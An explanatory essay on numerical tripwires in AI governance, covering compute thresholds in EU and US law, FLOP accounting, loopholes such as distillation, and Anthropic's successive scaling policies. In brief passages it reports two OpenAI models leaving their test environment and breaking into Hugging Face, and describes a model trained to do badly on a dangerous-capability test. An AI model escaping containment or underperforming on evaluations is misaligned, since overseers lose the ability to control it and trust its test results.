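# Do pre-committed numerical tripwires work for governing AI?

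## What a numerical tripwire is and how one can fail

A numerical tripwire is a threshold that a government or company sets in advance, together with a response it promises to carry out if a measured quantity crosses it. European regulators presume that an AI model has "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* summary. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promises to keep certain protections in place for models that reach its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A bill in the US House of Representatives would tax major AI companies at starting rates of 2% or 3% while unemployment is 5% or less, and at higher rates as unemployment rises, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A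 new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

People who propose numerical tripwires hope to settle a hard decision before the pressure arrives. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on who does what when the number is reached.

### The parts of a tripwire

Every tripwire has an indicator, a threshold and a response. The indicator is a measured quantity, such as training compute, a test score or an unemployment rate. The threshold is the value meant to trigger the response, and the response is whatever the rule's makers have promised will follow. The indicator stands in for a condition that people care about but cannot observe directly or soon enough, such as a model's ability to help a novice build a weapon, or job losses that come from AI rather than an ordinary recession.

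A tripwire also needs someone to measure the number, someone to declare a crossing, and someone with the power to change the rule. If an AI tax were tied to US unemployment, a statistical agency with no stake in the tax would do the measuring, and Congress would have to rewrite the tax schedule to change the rule. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without reopening the whole law, under a clause reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. Anthropic does all three jobs for its own thresholds. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say that a company which sets its own goals and judges its own progress is "grading its own homework". They also report that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the older version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have brought very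 costly safeguards or even a pause.

Numbers also differ in when they can be known and who can check them, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can get test results only once the model exists and can count users only after release. A user-count threshold is therefore not much use in a rule about handling training data. Outsiders can rerun a safety test, but to verify training compute they would have to monitor the developer's hardware, so the number available earliest is also one of the harder ones to audit. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York's experience with an earlier AI policy as a warning about letting firms alone decide whether a rule covers them. The result can be widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders see no filings and cannot tell whether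 firms are exempt or evading the rule.

A scope threshold determines who a rule covers but doesn't itself order any emergency action. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. The AI Act's compute line is also a scope threshold. An action trigger orders something to start or stop, as the unemployment bill would with its higher tax rates and as a company's capability threshold does if it blocks a release. Scope thresholds are common in regulation, and a slightly misplaced one covers a few firms too many or too few. A misplaced action trigger sets off an expensive response at the wrong time, and the people who must pay for that response have every reason to dispute the reading. Lawmakers' long experience with scope thresholds is therefore weak evidence that they can make action triggers work.

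### Why commit in advance

The classic argument for committing to a rule in advance comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy for its current situation can do worse than one that follows a rule, even if it is well informed and wants what the public wants. The paper's simplest example is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. Once houses stand there, however, the best available policy is to pay for dams and levees. Builders expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

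Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In the two-period version of the model, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and picks the best π₂. But people chose x₁ based partly on the π₂ they expected, so the government's calculation omits the effect of π₂ on x₁, multiplied by the effect of x₁ on social welfare (both directly and through x₂). Waiting does no harm only if that product is zero.

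Suppose an AI developer expects regulators to approve a finished model because the money is already spent and customers are waiting. The developer then has little reason to prepare costly safeguards during training. If regulators announce beforehand that they will refuse a model without those safeguards, and the developer believes them, it will act differently during training.

This closed a gap in the older case for rules. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) pointed out, advocates of monetary rules had no good reply to the observation that a central bank with discretion could always adopt whatever policy the rule would have prescribed. Milton Friedman had based his case on policymakers' ignorance. Kydland and Prescott's argument assumes neither ignorance nor bad motives, but it does require the rule to bind, so it gives little support to a promise that its maker can rewrite next month. They recommended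 simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and procedures that make changes slow in all but emergencies, such as a two-year delay before new rules take effect.

In AI policy such promises go by the name of if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. He calls X a "tripwire capability". (Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

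Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a "substantial" chance of success might mean more than 10%. In response, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. No one can run the real experiment, so developers use easier tests instead, and Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with the response starting when those tests show that the capability is near.

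When a company binds itself, the same firm makes the promise and is meant to change its behaviour, which is not quite Kydland and Prescott's set-up. Their mechanism can still operate inside the firm. For example, Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next standard by the time the models arrived.

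If-then commitments are also politically attractive because people who expect a dangerous capability within a year and people who think it will never arrive can agree to the same one. The sceptics expect it to require little more than testing. The newsletter Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" because the restrictions start only when there is evidence for them.

The disagreement returns later as a dispute about whether a model has crossed the line. In a second essay, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) observed that the companies' thresholds relied on phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", and that their tests were much easier than the feared task. These weaknesses did no harm while models failed the tests, but passing an easy test does not show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals",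 the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For instance, a model might guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A commitment of this kind is still only partly numerical, because the promise is in words and somebody has to judge what the test score implies about it.

### Why a fixed number can go wrong

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a central bank uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The simplest way this can happen is through manipulation. A developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold can just test half-heartedly, because a model can look harmless until someone prompts it differently, fine-tunes it or gives it more tools.

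A tripwire can also fail without anyone cheating. Kydland and Prescott took up the economist Robert Lucas's point that people adapt their behaviour to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships the policymaker estimated before choosing it. They simulated a government that estimated how firms invest, set the best tax credit for that behaviour, watched firms adapt, and estimated again. In one run the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, ending decidedly worse off than if the government had never varied the credit. In another the swings grew with every round.

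Kydland and Prescott's paper makes the best argument for rules, but it is also a warning about badly chosen ones. They proposed using economic theory to evaluate a rule before adopting it, and conceded that their own models were far from a tested theory. AI policy has an even weaker basis for evaluating rules. Karnofsky described if-then commitments as experiments with little mature science behind them, and expected that many of the tests of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

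A rule also cannot cover everything that might happen. The worst risk may be one that nobody wrote a threshold for. Harm may build up through many small incidents, which Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are poorly suited to handle. Or a less careful competitor may pull ahead while the careful firm waits. For that case, he suggested writing in an escape clause beforehand, which lets a developer stop complying if someone who ignores the rule is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes the commitment less credible. Anthropic's older policy had one in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

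### A worked example

A sensible threshold can become wrong when the estimates behind it change. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. If the probability of harm without it is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or when p exceeds C/L. If C is $10 billion and L is $200 billion, for example, the threshold is 5%. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. Karnofsky's criterion for a good tripwire follows the same logic. The mitigations should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications.

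Nobody observes p, the probability of harm, so the rule-makers use a test score instead. Suppose the test scores models from 0 to 100 and, on the evidence available at the time, p is the score divided by 1,000. A score of 50 then means a 5% probability of harm, so they write 50 into the rule.

Two years later, better tools let users get more out of a model with any given score, so the probability of harm is now the score divided by 500. The correct line has dropped to 25. A model that scores 40 has an 8% chance of causing harm and an expected loss of 16. The precaution costs only 10, but the rule doesn't require it. Suppose instead that defences against misuse had improved and the probability were the score divided by 2,000. A score of 50 would mean a 2.5% chance of harm and an expected loss of 5, yet the rule would still require the developer to spend 10 on the precaution. The correct line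 also depends on the precaution's cost, and if that fell to 4, the precaution would be worth taking at a 2% chance of harm.

European legislators anticipated some of this. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the compute threshold over time to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and for adding other measures of capability. Such updates are sensible, but they require someone to have the power to change the threshold, and that person could also use it when a change is merely convenient.

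### Kinds of failure, and a test

With the score of 50 still in the rule, a tripwire can fail in several ways.

- *Gaming* is changing the measured number without changing the thing it stands for. A developer trains a model to do badly on the test, and the model remains as dangerous as before.
- *Redefinition* is changing the indicator, the threshold or the response as the line comes near or after an indicator has crossed it. The 50 becomes a 70 in the month that a model scores 55. This may be honest, if the link between score and danger really has moved, so the reasons and the timing both need a look.
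- A *missed trigger* occurs when the harm or condition arrives and the number does not register it, or registers it too late. The model that scored 40 above is an example.
- A *false alarm* occurs when the number crosses the line although the condition is absent.
- *Non-enforcement* is the plainest failure: the number crosses, everyone can see that it has, and nobody carries out the response.

These failures can overlap. An authority that does not want to act will often find it less embarrassing to redefine a threshold than to ignore it openly, and a history of false alarms makes either choice easier to defend.

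A tripwire worked if the number registered the condition, the promised response followed, and that response differed from what people would have done anyway. The last condition is the hardest to check and the one most easily skipped. A cautious company might have added the same safeguards without a written policy, and a government that can no longer borrow cheaply will cut its deficit with or without a legal limit. Crediting the rule therefore requires a comparison, such as with similar governments that had no limit or with the same company before it made the promise.

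Periods without enforcement are ambiguous for the same reason. If builders believe the government will never pay for levees, they stay off the flood plain and nobody has to enforce anything. But the flood plain would also stay empty if nobody had wanted to build there.

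## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The law on advanced AI models relies mostly on two numbers. In the European Union, a developer takes on extra duties if it uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, unless it can persuade the European Commission that the model is an exception. In the United States, a short-lived executive order and then laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. These are all scope thresholds, which means that a developer that crosses one takes on testing, reporting and security duties but does not have to halt training.

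### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. Regulating dangerous abilities themselves would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, as Belfield explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). By then the model may already have done harm, or someone may have stolen it.

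Compute had also tracked capability well. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 four years earlier, and GPT-4 is obviously the more capable model. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. For those companies, compliance costs little compared with the run itself.

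Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are easy to spot. They need big buildings, a lot of electricity and chips whose sale governments can block, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present.

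### How to count the operations

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

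where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The guidelines apply this formula to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP on the same data, it would need about 505 billion parameters. Another model has only 600 million parameters but used more compute, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A rule based on model size alone would rank the first model higher.

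Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, a developer could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

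The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted, because the rest add no computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion in the formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

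A rule also has to specify which compute counts. The European Commission includes all compute that adds to the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text that a model writes), but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it builds on an existing model's weights, the compute used to train that model counts too.

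Developers may choose their own method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ when it had used 1.04 × 10²⁵. This gives a developer near the threshold a little room to game the number, but larger errors come from what the rules leave out of the count.

### The European presumption

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as one "with systemic risk". Its provider, usually the developer, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

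A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether something is a general-purpose model. The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation, having decided that some small research models were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the lower threshold in mid-2025 and another 126 that were possibly above it. By then, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

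A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, so notification can come months before the model exists. The provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep counting, because its own later training of the same model adds to the total.

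The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model does not match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof and must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It cannot rely on safeguards, since they do not remove the model's underlying capabilities. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties lapse, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

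The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It may consider the size of the model and of its training data, its benchmark results, or its reach, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users. This lets the Commission cover models that the threshold misses, but only if someone notices them.

The legal definition is relative, and the European Commission says it does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities, but the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ until somebody changes it. As the best models improve, a new model slightly above the threshold will still meet the presumption while plainly failing the definition. The provider can correct this false alarm through the rebuttal procedure, which takes some paperwork.

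A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that knows this figure can use up to 2 × 10²⁵, twice the Act's main threshold, without taking on the provider's duties. A company that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it faces a stricter limit of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission admits that few modifications reach it yet.

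The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure or add other indicators only by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that can amend non-essential parts of the law. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and postponed new criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A broader set of amendments to the Act, which applied from 27 July 2026, left the threshold in place, and in September *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

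### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that a company might still be bound by the duties if it keeps a model in-house.

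On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions. So the classification at least determined which providers had to answer the additional questions, as a scope threshold is meant to do.

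The Office may struggle to make much use of the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to a Commission document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and will use formal powers when talks are not enough. The Commission has long faced the same choice between talks and formal powers in policing national deficits.

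An incident in July had already shown how limited the EU's oversight was. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Providers above the threshold already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. By October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and funding of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

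The compute threshold is also limited because, once a model is in scope, its provider still largely decides what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, wants providers to disclose these decisions as their own choices. Outsiders also have difficulty following rebuttals because the Commission must protect the business secrets in the file.

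### The American line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered large computing clusters, defined by speed (more than 10²⁰ operations a second) and network capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The order had lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 Belfield still described 10²⁶ as larger than any training run yet carried out, so the order probably ended before many developers, if any, had reached its main threshold. It is therefore poor evidence on whether companies would have reported honestly. It does illustrate Kydland and Prescott's condition that a rule must bind, because developers knew that a president could cancel an executive order with a signature.

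California's legislature then passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same month, he asked for the expert study that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

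A year later Newsom signed SB 53. The law calls a company a "frontier developer" once it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with Europe's 3% of turnover. A state department reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

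New York's RAISE Act also began with a spending test, set at $100 million of compute. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and legislators had agreed to amend it to follow California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

Opponents in Washington have tried to block state AI laws regardless of their compute thresholds. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but a developer deciding how much to spend on complying with SB 53 had to allow for the chance that the law would not last.

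### One model between two thresholds

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without saying how much compute it had used. Epoch AI estimates the figure at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times the European threshold and two-thirds of the American one. An error of 30% in either direction would still leave GPT-5 between the two thresholds. Its actual compute would have to be more than 50% above the estimate to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶.

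On this estimate, GPT-5 was well inside the European category but outside the Californian one. OpenAI could still count as a frontier developer in California because of other models, but SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model, and GPT-5 would not have been one.

GPT-5 was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which people did not expect when they chose that threshold. Belfield had predicted that government evaluations would "begin in earnest" with GPT-5 and its rivals. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If OpenAI had doubled its training compute every six months in between, GPT-5 would have used about 28 times as much as GPT-4, or nearly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It actually used a little over three times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI finding better returns, for the moment, in the later stages of training, where models learn to reason at length.

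xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, came out at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ on Epoch AI's estimate. The two were broadly comparable in ability. A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore separated two models that a regulator interested in capability would have wanted to treat alike.

### How a fixed number drifts

According to Ansari, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that doubling rate, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A threshold that covers only the leading developers when legislators write it will therefore soon cover the next tier too.

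Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or fell to roughly a third each year. At exactly a third a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and 10²⁵ after about 25 months. But the estimate has a wide range, five to fourteen months for each halving, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

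Because of these trends, a regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced models should multiply the threshold by four each year, while one who wants to watch every model with a particular dangerous ability should divide it by three. Starting from 10²⁵, the first regulator's threshold would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years and the second's would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴, roughly 144 times lower.

Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That suits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. But it would have left GPT-5 below the threshold, and it would do nothing about a dangerous ability that takes less compute to achieve every year. The Act allows updates but contains no formula for them, so each change will require deciding whether to prioritise tracking the most advanced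 models or catching dangerous abilities, and companies with models near the threshold will have an interest in that decision.

### Capability that the count leaves out

Some of a model's capability now comes from computation done after training, when people use it. A developer can let a model work on a problem for much longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. The training thresholds don't count this inference compute. Ansari illustrates how large the gap could be with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it has enough inference compute. The second model would be at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

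The user has to pay for that extra computing on every question, which limits how many people can exploit it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also detect unusually heavy use. Neither gives much protection against someone who has money and a downloaded copy of the weights and needs the answer only once.

Distillation is another way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a large "parent" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller one. The European Commission leaves the parent's training compute out of the smaller model's total. Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 4.8 × 10²³. The smaller model's official total is about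 2.1 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the European threshold.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because counting the parent model's compute in full would put every small model derived from a large one under the heaviest rules, including models far too weak to warrant them. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a narrower approach and covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute.

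DeepSeek's models show both effects. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Training V3 had taken about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the additional training for R1 was small by comparison. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to teach a set of much smaller models to reason. R1 was a missed trigger under the compute threshold, because it was near the frontier of its day but used only about a third of the compute meant to identify such models. The Commission could in principle have designated it under the other criteria.

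Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of techniques for staying below a training threshold. Besides extra inference, the list includes fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and enlarging an already trained model. The European counting rules cover most of these techniques in principle, because they include the compute used to produce any weights a developer builds on. Developers can also split a training run across several sites or cloud providers, which makes the total harder for outsiders to see.

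### Who checks the figure

Every compute threshold so far has relied on developers to report their own numbers. As Ansari points out, no jurisdiction can independently confirm by technical means that a reported figure is right or that a developer has disclosed all its large training runs. The AI Office can now demand records, and a false answer could lead to a large fine, but the office would first need a reason to doubt the company's figure.

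A regulator could better check a developer's report by comparing it with cloud companies' billing records, which already show which chips a customer used and for how long. But these records do not cover developers' own data centres, and several of the largest developers have them. Electricity use can reveal a big cluster but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

The most ambitious proposal is to put a tamper-resistant meter on the chip itself. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained it. H100 chips already have counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the machine's owner can access them through the firmware.

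None of this proves that developers have misreported. Large companies also have reason to be careful, because many employees know roughly how big a training run was. But outsiders can't detect misreporting, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and argue for a more limited use of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy initial filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion.

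A filter's false alarms are easier to tolerate than its misses. A provider whose harmless model crosses the European threshold has to notify the regulator and argue its case, but perhaps nobody will examine a dangerous model that falls below it. This favours a low threshold with an easy exemption, and Europe's 10²⁵ with a rebuttal procedure is closer to that than California's 10²⁶ without one. However, a unit of 36 people cannot look closely at the hundreds of models a low threshold might catch. A filter also needs a second stage. Europe has one in its evaluations and designations, whereas SB 53 gives California no way to cover a worrying model below the threshold.

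Other proposals would change what the law measures. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argued for regulating companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Whether GPT-5 fell just above or below a compute threshold would then matter much less, because the law would cover OpenAI either way. This approach would also cover risks that arise inside a company before it releases anything.

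Bommasani and colleagues are wary of the usual measures of company size. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by head count, and DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build an influential model. The same measures would cover a large bank or carmaker that only experimented with AI. A test based only on AI spending avoids that problem and would miss fewer of the small but influential developers.

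In California and New York, the full duties apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Requiring both excludes the bank, along with any university that might one day reach 10²⁶ operations. But revenue reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance and is a weak indicator of danger, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing has lighter duties even if its model is the most capable in the world.

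Under the European law, by contrast, compute alone is enough to bring a model in, and the Commission can add others based on capability or reach. This is the better arrangement for a public-safety rule because the regulator can still catch a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses, though doing so depends on the regulator's own judgement and staff.

Bommasani and colleagues see more promise in thresholds based on direct tests of dangerous abilities for rules about misuse. They add that there is no agreement yet on which tests are reliable enough, and suggest that companies' own safety frameworks could be a starting point.

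## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on them. Anthropic had replaced the policy eight times by July 2026, and the successive versions are an unusually full record of what a company does with its thresholds as its models approach them.

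### The promise of 2023

The first version set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. ASL-2 applied to the models that existed then. ASL-3 required much better protection against misuse and theft, and applied once a model could, for instance, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic described these two levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

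Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for its safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe.

The procedures required Anthropic to test its models every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out their abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between the current model and the threshold for dangerous capabilities. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short in four ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had swapped the specified autonomy tasks for others. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody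 knew how to predict such a buffer with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses made its models noticeably more dangerous, which is believable. In response, it extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy removed most of the numbers. Anthropic had found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Its staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, instead of running preset tests. Anthropic also demoted one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing but no longer required ASL-3 safeguards.

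Anthropic widened its escape clause at the same time. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to write the next level's tests in advance, saying that thresholds do not fall into neat levels. It activated ASL-3 less than two months later, which would have triggered the old promise.

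Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before activation, and changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

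That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in the week before it had to comply, much as the US Congress relaxed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings deficit targets in 1987 when it was about to miss them. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have passed under the earlier footnote. The change counts as redefinition in the sense used here, even if the reasons for it were honest.

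### Activation without a crossing

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

The difference comes from version 2.0, which required the developer to show that a model was safely below a threshold. Failing to show this was enough to trigger the response, so the threshold became a judgement about the state of the evidence. Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer cite low scores as evidence of safety, but high scores did not prove danger either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). By the time such a trial ends, there is a more powerful model to assess.

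This episode is the closest the policy has come to a tripwire that worked. The response followed, and Anthropic says it built its classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) to comply with ASL-3. It might have built something similar anyway, since other developers did, though some of them were copying Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before anyone there noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

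"Cannot rule out" is a workable standard when the required response is manageable, and Anthropic says that ASL-3 was manageable. The standard is much harder to follow when the response might be a pause, because a company would then have to stop on the basis of ambiguous evidence.

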